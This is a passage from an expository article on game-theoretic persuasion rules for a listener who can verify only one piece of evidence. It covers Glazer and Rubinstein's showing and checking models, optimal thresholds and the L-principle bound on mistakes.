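# Optimal persuasion rules for a listener who can verify only one piece of evidence

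## The persuasion problem

In game theory, a persuasion problem involves a speaker who knows all the relevant facts and asks a listener to accept a request. The listener can verify only a small part of those facts before deciding. He wants to accept only if the facts justify it, while the speaker wants acceptance whatever the facts are. The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein asked which decision rule would make the listener err least often when he sees just one piece of evidence. They studied the question in two models, one in which the speaker picks the evidence and one in which the listener does.

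*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) begins with a job interview. A worker applies for a position and describes her record in two similar past jobs. The employer would like to hire her if her average performance was above a certain level, but he has time to question only one of her former employers thoroughly. He also cannot punish her for lying. An unqualified applicant who lies risks only rejection, and she would be rejected anyway if she told the truth. So the employer should expect every applicant to claim that she is qualified.

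A judge has the same problem if he would release a suspect only when the two witnesses against him substantially contradict each other, but can investigate only one of them. So does an investigator who must determine whether two medical procedures were harmful in combination, when verifying the details of more than one would cost too much. In each case, the right decision depends on how several facts combine, but the listener can verify only one of them. The judge is worse off than the employer because one testimony alone may not help at all in judging whether the two conflict, whereas a strong record in one job at least makes a strong average more likely.

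### Why the source of a fact matters

A listener should not simply take the one verified fact at face value. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) illustrates why with an election. Ten people will vote, and a speaker who knows all ten views mentions that three particular voters support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, the listener would naturally infer that these three represent the majority and that A will probably win. If the speaker is trying to convince the listener that A will win, the same true statement is a weak argument, because the speaker may have deliberately picked three supporters.

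Three supporters are much weaker evidence when a partisan picks them than when they turn up in a random sample. Suppose that each of ten voters is equally likely to support either candidate, independently of the others, and that A needs at least six votes. Before anyone speaks, A's chance of winning is about 38 percent. If a friend asks three voters at random and all three support A, the chance rises to 77 percent, because A then needs only three of the remaining seven. Suppose instead that a partisan looks through all ten views and names three supporters whenever he can find them, with no pattern in which three he names. He proves only that A has at least three supporters, which is true about 95 percent of the time, so A's chance rises from 38 percent to just 40.

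Inferences of this kind belong to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people take an utterance to mean beyond its literal content. The philosopher Paul Grice explained many of them by a cooperative principle, under which each party assumes that the other is trying to help. That assumption fails when one party is trying to win. Glazer and Rubinstein instead imagine a designer who sets the rules of interpretation before the conversation starts, choosing them so that the listener makes the right decision as often as possible, given that a self-interested speaker knows the rules and will exploit them.

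When an interested party offers evidence that only mildly favours her conclusion, the listener can end up less convinced of it than before. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. In the model in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022), it happens only if the listener expects the speaker to be trying to persuade him and to prefer her strongest evidence. An employer with these expectations who sees a lukewarm reference from one job will think less of the applicant's performance in the job she chose not to document.

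### States, rules and mistakes

A *state* is the full list of facts, and an *aspect* is one component of it. For the job applicant, the state is a pair (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is her performance in the first job and x₂ her performance in the second. The economics papers also call the state the speaker's type. The *accept states*, which form the set A, are those in which a fully informed listener would accept. The remaining states are *reject states* and form the set R. The speaker knows the state, but the listener knows only the probability p(x) of each state x.

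A *persuasion rule* is the listener's announced plan for what to check, if anything, and when to accept. Both models assume *commitment*, meaning the listener must follow the rule even if, after hearing the speaker, he would prefer not to. Glazer and Rubinstein mention protecting his reputation as one possible reason he would follow it. That reason applies to an employer who interviews many applicants but may not apply to one who hires only once.

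The speaker knows the rule and does whatever gives her the best chance of acceptance. Call that best chance α(x) when the state is x. In an accept state the listener errs by rejecting, so the probability of a mistake there is μ(x) = 1 − α(x). In a reject state he errs by accepting, so it is μ(x) = α(x). The *mistake probability* of the whole rule weights each state by how likely it is:

mistake probability = Σ p(x) · μ(x), summed over all states x.

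An optimal rule is one that makes this sum as small as possible.

For example, suppose that the applicant's record in each of two jobs is good or bad with equal chances, independently, and that the employer wants to hire her only if both records are good. Each of the four states has probability 1/4, and only good–good is an accept state. If he hires anyone who can produce one good reference, he errs in both mixed states, so the mistake probability is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If he turns everyone away, he errs only in the good–good state, and the mistake probability is 1/4. The reference rule therefore does worse than ignoring the evidence, even though it sounds reasonable. If he wanted to hire anyone with at least one good record, the same rule would make no mistakes, because every qualified applicant could produce a good reference and no unqualified applicant could.

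The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but the same method of analysis works when they are not. If a mistake in state x causes the listener a loss of c(x), he minimises Σ p(x) · c(x) · μ(x), where a larger loss has the same effect as a higher probability. The choice of rule may well change. If turning away a strong applicant is three times as bad as hiring a weak one, rejecting everybody scores 3/4 in the small case above and the reference rule still scores 1/2, so the reference rule is now the better of the two.

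The mistake probability leaves out the speaker's welfare. In one example with 25 equally likely states, Glazer and Rubinstein find two rules that tie for the lowest mistake probability, at 8/25. The speaker wins acceptance with probability 17/25 under the first rule and 9/25 under the second. A designer who also cared about the speaker would clearly prefer the first, though the two rules are equally good for the listener.

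### Two timelines

The single piece of evidence can reach the listener in two ways. In the *showing model*, from the 2006 paper, the speaker decides what the listener sees. In the *checking model*, from the 2004 paper, the speaker can only talk, and the listener decides what to verify.

| Step | Showing model | Checking model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The listener announces which pieces of evidence will win acceptance, and with what probability. | The listener announces, for each claim the speaker might make, how he will choose an aspect to check and which values will win acceptance. |
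| 2 | Chance draws the state, and only the speaker learns it. | Chance draws the state, and only the speaker learns it. |
| 3 | The speaker presents one piece of evidence from those available to her. | The speaker makes any claim she likes, true or false. |
| 4 | The listener checks nothing further. | The listener checks at most one aspect, by lottery if his rule includes one, and learns its true value. |
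| 5 | The listener accepts or rejects, as his rule prescribes. | The listener accepts or rejects, as his rule prescribes. |

In the showing model, the applicant chooses one reference to hand over, and the employer might, for instance, hire her if it reaches a threshold he set beforehand. In the checking model, she describes both jobs, and the employer then decides whom to call.

The showing model also covers evidence other than the value of an aspect. In each state x, the speaker has a set σ(x) of statements she can make, and making a statement proves that the state is one where that statement is available. She can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. The model allows a fact to be provable even when its absence is not. An applicant with a professional licence can show it, while an applicant without one may have no way to prove that she lacks it. A "piece" of evidence can also be a bundle.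 If the listener has time for two facts, each pair the speaker could present counts as a single statement.

In both models, the listener sees one fact and the speaker always wants acceptance. The listener may use a lottery to decide whether to accept after seeing the evidence in the showing model, or to choose which aspect to check in the checking model. A *deterministic rule* uses no lottery. In the showing model with finitely many states, some deterministic rule is always at least as good as any random one, but in the checking model, random checking is often strictly better.

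Glazer and Rubinstein trace the difference to what the speaker can foresee. If she knows which aspect the listener will check after each claim, then choosing a claim amounts to choosing which fact he will see. He learns nothing more from her claim, because she can lie freely about the other aspects. A checking model without lotteries is therefore a special case of the showing model. In theory, a listener who can verify any one aspect and can commit to his rule never loses by choosing the check himself, because he can always let the speaker name the aspect. Any advantage over the showing model must come from keeping the speaker uncertain about which aspect he will check.

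### Cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion

Economists have several better-known models of a speaker and a listener, whom they usually call the sender and the receiver. These models differ from the persuasion problem in what the sender can prove or in who makes a binding promise.

In *cheap talk*, the receiver can verify nothing. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a better-informed sender then reports, in effect, only a range within which her information lies. When the sender wants acceptance in every state, talk cannot influence the decision at all, because every sender would say whatever won acceptance. The receiver's equilibrium choice then depends only on the prior probability of an accept state, as Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) explain in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* for a version of the game that they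 ran in the laboratory.

At the other extreme, models of *full disclosure* let the sender prove everything she knows. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes the classic argument, which goes back to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The receiver assumes the worst about anything the sender withholds, so the sender gains nothing by concealing it and all the information comes out. This argument fails when the sender can prove only one fact. Every applicant, strong or weak, must leave one job undocumented, so the employer cannot infer from the gap that the applicant is hiding something bad.

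*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the sender the power to commit. In its leading example, a prosecutor chooses in advance how to investigate and must report the full result to a judge. Only 30 percent of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor can design the investigation so that a rational judge convicts 60 percent of them. The judge gains nothing, because she is still wrong 30 percent of the time, as she would be if she acquitted everyone, though her errors are now convictions of the innocent. Glazer and Rubinstein instead ask how well the listener can do when he designs the procedure.

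Glazer and Rubinstein's work differs from cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion because the receiver can commit, whereas in those three families the receiver commits to nothing. Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, fit the three into one framework by varying whether the sender's information is verifiable and how far the sender can commit. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) treats the papers that followed Glazer and Rubinstein as a separate line of research about whether the receiver benefits from commitment.

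*Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) makes the comparison most directly, because it holds the evidence fixed and changes only who commits. If the sender commits, she first announces which evidence she will present in each state, and the receiver then chooses his best response to what he sees. If the receiver commits, he first announces which evidence he will accept, and the sender then looks for evidence that qualifies. The paper's example of sender commitment is a prosecutor before a judge, and its example of receiver commitment is a company that tests job candidates and promises to hire those who do well.

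## Which single fact should persuade

In the showing model, a deterministic rule is a list of facts. The speaker persuades the listener exactly when she can show at least one fact on the list.

When there are two aspects, the list has two parts, V₁ and V₂, which Glazer and Rubinstein call the sets of *persuasive facts*. V₁ contains the values of the first aspect that win acceptance, and V₂ contains those of the second. An applicant with the record (x₁, x₂) gets the job if x₁ is in V₁ or x₂ is in V₂. The employer wrongly rejects her if she deserves the job but neither value is on the list, and wrongly hires her if she does not deserve it but at least one value is. Adding a fact to the list can only reduce wrongful rejections and increase wrongful hires.

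### Where to set the bar

Suppose a speaker wants to show that her average performance in two tasks was above the population's average. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of the population that did worse than she did in the first and second tasks. The two scores are independent and uniform on 0 to 1, and her request deserves acceptance if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. She can document her score in only one task. This is called the *unit-square example* because the possible states (x₁, x₂) fill a square with sides of length 1. The probability of any region in the square equals its area.

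The speaker picks which task the listener checks, and she will pick the one that makes her look better. A literal-minded listener might overlook this and accept any score of at least 1/2, because she needs an average of at least 1/2. Accepting a score of 0.6 would be sensible if he had picked the task himself, since the other score would then have a 60 percent chance of being at least 0.4, enough to bring the average to 1/2.

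Let the listener instead accept any score of at least z, in either task, where z is 1/2 or more. He then misjudges two groups of speakers:

- He wrongly accepts lopsided speakers, who reach z in one task but did so badly in the other that their scores add up to less than 1. Those who qualify through the first task fill a right triangle in the square with two sides of length 1 − z, and so do those who qualify through the second. Each triangle has area (1 − z)²/2, which makes (1 − z)² in all.
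- He wrongly rejects steady speakers, who fall short of z in both tasks although their scores add up to at least 1. They fill a single right triangle with two sides of length 2z − 1, which has area (2z − 1)²/2.

Adding the two groups gives

mistake probability = (1 − z)² + (2z − 1)²/2.

| Bar z | Lopsided speakers accepted | Steady speakers rejected | Mistake probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
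| 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.020 | 0.180 |
| 2/3 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.167 |
| 3/4 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.320 | 0.330 |

The slope of the formula is 6z − 4, which is zero at z = 2/3. There the mistake probability is 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6, compared with 1/4 for the literal-minded listener. A bar below 1/2 is worse still, because every deserving speaker already qualifies at 1/2 and a lower bar only admits more undeserving ones. Setting different bars for the two tasks would not help either. Glazer and Rubinstein's general lower bound on mistakes implies that no rule gets below 1/6.

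The best rule still treats some speakers badly. A speaker with scores of 0.7 and 0.1 is accepted with an average of 0.4, while one who scored 0.6 in both tasks is rejected. The listener could accept the second speaker by lowering the threshold to 0.6, but he would then also have to accept everyone who scored between 0.6 and 2/3 in one task and very low in the other.

Glazer and Rubinstein give another way to see why the threshold should be 2/3. Suppose the speaker always shows her better score, t. To the listener, her other score is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and t. Her request deserves acceptance if that other score is at least 1 − t, which has probability (2t − 1)/t. For a score of 0.6, this is only one in three, rather than the 60 percent that the literal-minded listener would assume. The probability reaches one half when t = 2/3.

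Letting the speaker choose the task helps the listener only if he requires a higher score. If he always looked at the first task, his best rule would be to accept a score of at least 1/2, and he would err with probability 1/4. If he lets her choose and keeps the threshold at 1/2, he does no better. If he raises the threshold to 2/3, a speaker who cannot meet it reveals that both her scores are below 2/3, which is more than he could learn by looking at one task he picked himself.

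If a wrongful acceptance is c times as bad for the listener as a wrongful rejection, the same calculation gives a best common bar of (1 + c)/(2 + c). When c is 3, he should set the bar at 4/5.

### A test for each fact

Thresholds are natural when a higher value is always better news. In other problems, the best list might contain any combination of values. Two aspects with ten possible values each allow 2²⁰ lists, or about a million. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the best list must pass a simple test applied to one fact at a time.

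Take some value s of the first aspect and leave V₂ as it is. Among speakers whose first aspect is s, those who have a persuasive fact in the second aspect will win acceptance whether or not s is on the list. So the listener should look only at the others, for whom s would decide the matter. If s is in V₁, the accept states in this group must be at least as probable as the reject states:

p{(s, x₂) in A with x₂ not in V₂} ≥ p{(s, x₂) in R with x₂ not in V₂}.

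If s is not in V₁, the inequality must run the other way. The same conditions apply to V₂, with the roles of the aspects exchanged. These conditions must hold because otherwise the listener could do better by changing the list. If a fact on the list fails the test, removing it corrects more wrongful acceptances than it creates wrongful rejections, and no other speaker's outcome changes. If a fact off the list fails, adding it helps him in the same way.

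In the unit square, this test again gives a threshold of 2/3. Suppose V₂ contains every score of at least 2/3. Then a first score of s matters only to speakers whose second score is below 2/3, and those speakers deserve acceptance if their second score is at least 1 − s. When s is 2/3, exactly half of them do. This share rises with s, so the list should include first scores above 2/3 and exclude those below it.

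Whether a fact should persuade depends on which other facts do. A score of 0.6 in the first task should persuade if scores in the second never count, because everyone with that score then has to rely on it, and 60 percent of them deserve acceptance. Once high scores in the second task also count, many of the deserving speakers with 0.6 can persuade with their second score instead. Those who still need the 0.6 are mostly undeserving, so it should no longer persuade.

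A list can pass the test without being the best one. For example, the judge wants to release a suspect only if two witnesses' testimonies contradict each other. Each witness gives one of four versions of events, all 16 combinations are equally likely, and the testimonies conflict whenever the versions differ. The suspect's lawyer can show the judge what one witness really says.

Suppose the judge releases the suspect if the lawyer shows that either witness gives version 3 or version 4. He errs in four of the 16 states. He wrongly releases the suspect when both witnesses give version 3 or both give version 4, and he wrongly holds him when one gives version 1 and the other version 2, which can happen in two ways. The list passes the test, but the judge would err in just as many states if he released every suspect without looking at anything, since the testimonies agree in four states.

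No single change to the rule helps. If the judge also accepts version 2 from the first witness, he corrects the state (2, 1), where the first witness gives version 2 and the second gives version 1, but he now errs in (2, 2), where he was right before. If he then accepts version 2 from the second witness too, he corrects (1, 2) without adding an error, because he is already wrong about (2, 2). He now accepts versions 2, 3 and 4 from either witness and errs in only three states, and no deterministic rule can do better. The test is applied to one fact at a time, so it misses improvements that require adding two facts together.

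### Ignoring valid evidence

So far the listener has responded to the speaker's freedom to choose evidence by demanding stricter values, but sometimes no stricter value exists. In the *majority-of-three example*, each of three aspects is independently good or bad with equal probability, and the listener should accept the request if at least two are good. An employer, for instance, might want to hire an applicant if she did well in at least two of her three previous jobs, but have time to check only one reference.

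The obvious rule is to accept any applicant who shows a good reference. The employer then never rejects a deserving applicant, since they can all produce one. But he wrongly accepts applicants who did well in just one job, which is the case in three of the eight states, so his probability of a mistake is 3/8.

Now suppose he announces that he will consider only the reference from her first job. He wrongly hires an applicant who did well only in that job and wrongly rejects one who did badly only in that job. He is right in the other six states, so his probability of a mistake falls to 2/8 = 1/4. He does better even though he ignores good references from the other two jobs, which are true, verifiable and relevant to his decision.

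| Jobs that count | States wrongly accepted | States wrongly rejected | Mistake probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 1/2 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| First or second | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Any of the three | 3 | 0 | 3/8 |

Counting the first two jobs does equally well overall, but its only mistakes are wrongful acceptances, so an employer who particularly dislikes turning away good applicants should prefer it. Counting all three is never best, however he weighs the two kinds of mistake. An applicant who did well in at least two jobs must have done well in the first or the second, so counting the third as well helps only an applicant whose one good record is in that job, and she should not get the position.

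In the showing model, the employer's lowest possible probability of a mistake is 1/4. He can do better if he can choose which reference to check and the applicant can't predict his choice.

Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a version in which three aspects are independent and uniform on 0 to 1, and the request deserves acceptance if at least two of them are above 1/2. They ask whether a value of 0.9 is more persuasive than one of 0.6. One optimal rule is to accept the request if the speaker shows that the first aspect is above 1/2, and to ignore the other two aspects. Under this rule, 0.6 in the first aspect is as persuasive as 0.9, and more persuasive than 0.9 in the second. A very high value is no more useful than a moderately high one because the right decision depends only on whether each aspect is above 1/2, and the aspects are independent, so a higher value in one doesn't make the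 others more likely to be above 1/2.

Selective listening also helps when the speaker can show more than one fact. In another of their examples, there are five facts, each supporting the speaker with probability 1/2, and the listener wants to accept if at least three do. She can show at most two. If he accepts any two supporting facts, he errs in all ten states with exactly two of them, so his mistake probability is 10/32. If he puts the facts in a row and accepts only two adjacent supporting facts, his mistake probability falls to 5/32. He wrongly accepts in four states and wrongly rejects in one, where only the first, third and fifth facts support her and no two of them are adjacent.

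The listener can do slightly better by dividing the five facts into a group of three and a group of two, and being persuaded only by two supporting facts from the same group. Any three facts include two from the same group, so every deserving speaker succeeds. The undeserving speaker succeeds only if her two supporting facts share a group, which they do in four of the ten states. The mistake probability is 4/32, and no rule achieves a lower one.

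A rule like this sounds arbitrary, but Glazer and Rubinstein suggest it would be more appealing if the grouping were obvious. If the five facts were the opinions of Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, for example, the listener could find two people of the same gender more persuasive than a man and a woman.

### How much choice to allow

Before Glazer and Rubinstein, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) asked in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* whether a party who can verifiably disclose some but not all of her private information should be free to choose what she discloses. They found that restricting her choice can, under certain circumstances, make her disclosures more informative and so lead to better economic decisions. Glazer and Rubinstein note that one can read the paper as a search for the best deterministic rule when every aspect is good or bad and the request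 deserves acceptance if the number of good aspects exceeds some level. The majority-of-three example is a small case of that problem.

However, the receiver may learn either more or less as the number of signals the sender can choose from grows. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) describes this result from Fishman and Hagerty's analysis, in which the sender shows one good-or-bad signal and always picks the most favourable. Under some conditions, what the receiver learns eventually shrinks to nothing as the number of signals grows. The paper explains the result by two opposing effects. A larger pool lets the sender be more selective, which makes a good signal less informative, but it also gives a sender with a good case a better chance of finding a good signal to show.

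Some made-up numbers illustrate both effects. Suppose a project is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and fifty independent tests are available. Each test has a 30 percent chance of giving a good result if the project is sound and a 10 percent chance if it is unsound. The promoter can show an investor one result, and the investor accepts if it is good.

If the investor names a single test in advance, he errs 40 percent of the time, mostly because sound projects usually fail any given test. If he names five tests and lets the promoter choose among them, he errs only 29 percent of the time, because most sound projects pass at least one of the five and most unsound ones pass none. If the promoter may choose from all fifty, she can nearly always find a good result, and the investor does hardly better than a coin toss. A shortlist of five is the best he can do with these numbers.

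When evidence comes in finer grades than good and bad, having a larger pool to choose from need not make the chosen piece uninformative. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, studied an evaluator who sees one observation, which is the quality he cares about plus random noise. They compared an observation drawn at random with the highest of several, such as the best customer review a merchant could find. The evaluator knows how many observations the merchant chose from, so he can allow for the best review being flattering. He therefore cares whether noise makes the best review vary more or less than a random one.

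Whether the evaluator gains from letting the merchant choose the review depends on how the noise is distributed. With normally distributed noise, he always gains, because the highest of several observations varies less than a single random one. With exponentially distributed noise, where very high values are more common, he always loses. With uniform noise, he gains if he mainly wants to avoid wrongful acceptances and loses if he mainly wants to avoid wrongful rejections. In the normal case, he could in principle identify the true quality from a single review if the merchant picked it from an unlimited number, but Di Tillio and colleagues found that his accuracy would approach this limit extremely slowly as the number of reviews grew.

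## The lower bound on mistakes

To show that 2/3 is the best threshold in the unit square, Glazer and Rubinstein looked for small groups of states in which every rule must produce some mistakes. Adding up these mistakes over separate groups gives a lower bound on the mistake probability, and any rule that reaches the bound is optimal. They could not compare 2/3 with every alternative because there are infinitely many rules, including ones under which the listener accepts an irregular set of scores, requires elaborate claims or decides by lottery.

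### Two ways to imitate a deserving speaker

An employer wants to hire an applicant only if her records in two previous jobs are both good, but he can check only one of them. If he hires an applicant with good records in both after checking the first job, an applicant who did well only in that job can make the same claims and get hired too. If he checks the second job instead, an applicant who did well only in the second job can do the same. He can reject both of these undeserving applicants only by rejecting the deserving one as well.

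In the checking model with two aspects, an *L* consists of an accept state (i, j), a reject state (i, s) with the same first value, and a reject state (t, j) with the same second value. On a grid with one aspect on each axis, the three points form a right angle with the accept state at the corner.

The *L-principle* is the theorem that, under any rule, the mistake probabilities in these three states add up to at least one:

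μ(i, j) + μ(i, s) + μ(t, j) ≥ 1.

To prove it, take any rule and let m be the claim that gives the speaker in state (i, j) her best chance of acceptance. After hearing m, the listener checks nothing with probability π₀, the first aspect with probability π₁ and the second with probability π₂, where π₀ + π₁ + π₂ = 1. Let a₀ be 1 if he accepts after checking nothing and 0 if he rejects. Define a₁ in the same way for when he finds i in the first aspect, and a₂ for when he finds j in the second.

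1. In state (i, j), the listener errs whenever he rejects, so μ(i, j) = π₀(1 − a₀) + π₁(1 − a₁) + π₂(1 − a₂).
2. The speaker in state (i, s) can also claim m. She wins if the listener accepts without checking, or if he checks the first aspect and accepts the value i. So μ(i, s) ≥ π₀a₀ + π₁a₁. Her chance may be higher than this, because she may have a better claim or may win even when he checks the second aspect.
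3. The speaker in state (t, j) can claim m as well, and she passes a check of the second aspect. So μ(t, j) ≥ π₀a₀ + π₂a₂.

Adding the three lines gives a total of at least π₀ + π₁ + π₂ + π₀a₀ = 1 + π₀a₀, which is at least 1. Whatever the outcome of the lottery, the listener either rejects the deserving speaker or accepts at least one of her imitators. The extra term π₀a₀ appears because a listener who accepts without checking accepts both imitators.

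A lottery can therefore spread the mistake over the three states, but the mistake probabilities in those states still add up to at least one. If the employer checks a randomly chosen job, for example, he always hires the deserving applicant and hires each of the other two half the time. Every state has probability 1/4, so no rule can have a mistake probability below 1/4, which he already achieves by turning everyone away.

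When the three states in an L are not equally likely, the L still accounts for a mistake probability of at least that of its least likely state, because the listener can at best confine the mistake to that state.

### Counting separate Ls

When all states are equally likely, we can define the number of mistakes as the sum of μ(x) over all states. A state in which the listener errs half the time counts as half a mistake. If there are H Ls and no two share a state, each contributes at least one mistake, so every rule makes at least H mistakes. With N states in all, the mistake probability is at least H/N.

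In *Problems and results in Extremal Combinatorics- II*, the mathematician Noga Alon describes the same constraint as a covering problem. Each state is a point whose weight is its mistake probability, and the weights in every L must add up to at least one. A point's weight counts towards every L that contains it, but Ls that share no points each need their own weight.

Glazer and Rubinstein illustrate the method with two aspects that each take a whole-number value from 1 to 5. All 25 states are equally likely, and the request deserves acceptance if the two values add up to at least 7. If the listener accepts only when shown a 5, he wrongly accepts in the states (1, 5) and (5, 1) and wrongly rejects in (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 4), for a total of five mistakes. Accepting a 4 as well would correct all three wrongful rejections but add four wrongful acceptances, raising the total to six.

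To show that no rule makes fewer than five mistakes, it is enough to find five Ls, no two of which share a state. In the grid below, A marks an accept state, and cells with the same number belong to the same L. A dot marks a reject state that the argument does not use.

| Second aspect | First aspect 1 | First aspect 2 | First aspect 3 | First aspect 4 | First aspect 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
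| 5 | 1 | A1 | A | A | A |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | A2 | A5 | A |
| 3 | · | · | 3 | A3 | A |
| 2 | · | · | 4 | 5 | A4 |
| 1 | · | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The L numbered 2, for instance, has its corner at the accept state (3, 4). The reject state (1, 4) shares its second value, and the reject state (3, 1) shares its first. If the listener accepts the speaker in (3, 4) because of her 3, he also accepts the speaker in (3, 1). If he accepts her because of her 4, he also accepts the speaker in (1, 4). Under "show me a 5" he rejects all three speakers, so his only mistake in this L is rejecting the speaker in (3, 4). He also makes one mistake in each of the other four Ls, and none in the ten states outside them. The rule is therefore optimal, with a mistake probability of 5/25, or 1/5.

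### Why 1/6 is the minimum in the unit square

The same argument works with areas instead of counts of states when the aspects can take any value from 0 to 1. The unit square divides into nine squares with sides of length 1/3, and the diagonal from top left to bottom right cuts each of these into two triangles. This makes 18 triangles, each with an area of 1/18.

The upper half of the centre square is a triangle containing the steady speakers whom the listener wrongly rejects when he sets the threshold at 2/3. One of them has scores of 0.6 and 0.5. Lowering her first score by 1/3 gives a speaker with about 0.27 and 0.5, and lowering her second score by 1/3 gives one with 0.6 and about 0.17. Neither deserves acceptance, and each shares one score with the steady speaker, so the three states form an L. Every other point in the triangle belongs to an L of the same kind. Together, these Ls fill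 the triangle and two copies of it, one shifted left by 1/3 and the other down by 1/3.

Glazer and Rubinstein match up two more families of triangles in a similar way:

| Accept states | Reject states with the same second score | Reject states with the same first score | Where the 2/3 threshold goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre square, upper half | Middle-left square, upper half | Bottom-middle square, upper half | Centre square |
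| Middle-right square, lower half | Middle-left square, lower half | Bottom-right square, lower half | Bottom-right square |
| Top-middle square, lower half | Top-left square, lower half | Bottom-middle square, lower half | Top-left square |

The nine triangles in the table are all different, so no state belongs to two of these Ls. In each L the mistake probabilities add up to at least one, so the total for a row is at least the area of one triangle, 1/18. The three rows together give at least 3/18, or 1/6, which equals the mistake probability of the 2/3 threshold. The L-principle also covers lotteries, so the listener could not do better here by choosing at random which score to check.

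### When the speaker picks the evidence

Glazer and Rubinstein define an L more generally in their 2006 paper because the showing model allows evidence other than the value of an aspect. An L consists of an accept state x and a set T of reject states such that every statement available in x is also available in at least one state in T. The L-principle again holds that the mistake probabilities of x and the states in T add up to at least one.

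The proof is shorter than in the checking model. Let s be the statement that gives the speaker her best chance of acceptance, α(x), in state x. The statement s is also available in some state t in T, so the speaker's best chance there, α(t), is at least α(x). The mistake probabilities in x and t are 1 − α(x) and α(t), which add up to at least one. Any other states in T can only increase the total.

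The number of reject states in an L can now vary. One is enough if an undeserving speaker can produce all of a deserving speaker's evidence, but if the deserving speaker has many pieces of evidence, it may take many imitators to match them all. The proof also shows that the accept state and a single reject state already account for a full mistake, because one imitator can copy everything the listener sees. The employer who checks a random job can spread the mistake over two imitators only because neither knows which job he will check.

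With two aspects, the same three states form an L in both models, so the minimums of 1/5 in the grid and 1/6 in the unit square also apply to the showing model.

Counting only separate Ls does not always give a high enough bound, but counting overlapping ones can help. In the majority-of-three example, an applicant with good records in only the first two jobs can show either of those records or the bad third one. An applicant who did well only in the first job and one who did well only in the second can together show all three of these records, so the three applicants form an L. There are two more Ls like it, one for each of the other pairs of jobs. Under a deterministic rule, each state is either a full mistake or no mistake. No state belongs to all three Ls, so the employer must make at least two mistakes in the eight states, which gives the minimum of 1/4 for the showing model.

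The same reasoning applies when there are five facts, the speaker can show two, and a majority must support her. Each of the ten states with exactly three supporting facts forms an L with the three states in which one of those facts no longer supports her. A state with two supporting facts belongs to three Ls, since any of the other three facts could be the missing one. Three mistakes can therefore cover at most nine of the ten Ls, so the listener must make at least four. Dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two achieves this minimum, with a mistake probability of 4/32. Lotteries cannot help in the showing model, so both minimums also hold for random rules.

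### The cost of seeing only one fact

The bound separates mistakes that a better rule could prevent from those caused by the limit on evidence. In the unit square, a better threshold reduces the literal-minded listener's probability of a mistake by 1/12. He could avoid the remaining 1/6 only by checking both scores.

A deserving speaker in an L can show one aspect to prove that she is not the first imitator, or the other to prove that she is not the second, but she cannot prove both at once. Jesse Bull and Joel Watson also study how to design rules for people with evidence, and they assume a condition called *normality*, which means that anyone who can distinguish herself from each of two others can distinguish herself from both together. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that their own model does not satisfy this condition.

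Sometimes the limit makes evidence useless. Suppose a judge wants to release a suspect only if two testimonies agree, each witness gives one of three versions of events, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The nine states divide completely into three separate Ls:

- (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2)
- (2, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 3)
- (3, 3), (1, 3) and (3, 1)

Every rule therefore leads to at least three mistakes. The judge makes exactly three if he refuses every request without investigating anyone, because refusal is a mistake only in the three states where the testimonies agree. His mistake probability is then 1/3, and investigating one witness cannot lower it.

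A mistake probability of 1/3 is the worst case for a listener who can check one of two aspects. Let δ be the probability of an accept state. If he rejects everyone, he errs with probability δ. He could instead ask the speaker to describe both aspects. If her description would justify acceptance, he flips a fair coin to choose which aspect to check, and accepts if it is as she described. Every deserving speaker can then win by telling the truth, while an undeserving one must lie about at least one aspect and so fails at least half the time. Under this rule, his mistake probability is at most (1 − δ)/2. He can therefore keep it to 1/3 or less by rejecting everyone when δ is at most 1/3 and using the coin rule when δ is larger.

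With more than two aspects, the L-principle still holds, but its bound may be too low. Sher (2014), in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, proved that in the checking model, the inequalities for all the Ls together are guaranteed to give the exact minimum only when the listener can check all but one of the aspects. A listener who can check one of two aspects meets this condition, so a linear programme built on these inequalities can find the best rule in that case.

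A listener who can check only one of three aspects cannot always reach the lower bound given by the L-principle. Suppose each aspect is good or bad with equal chance, and the request deserves acceptance if the number of good aspects is even. Changing any one aspect of an accept state gives a reject state, so each deserving speaker has three close imitators, and any two of them form an L with her. If the listener accepts every deserving speaker, the L-principle requires only that any two imitators' chances of acceptance add up to at least 1. A chance of 1/2 for each would satisfy this and give a mistake probability of 1/4. But whichever aspect the listener checks, he exposes only one of the three imitators and accepts the other two, so the three imitators' chances must add up to at least 2, an average of at least 2/3 each. Sher found that the minimum mistake probability is 1/3.

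## Why a fixed verdict suffices when the speaker picks the evidence

A listener could sometimes accept a piece of evidence that they find only moderately convincing. For example, an employer might hire every applicant who shows an excellent reference and toss a coin for those who show a good one. The showing model allows this because a persuasion rule gives each statement s a probability f(s) that the listener accepts after seeing it. Under a deterministic rule, f(s) is always 0 or 1.

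Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the listener never needs the values in between. Their theorem has two parts:

- If the number of states is finite, at least one optimal persuasion rule is deterministic.
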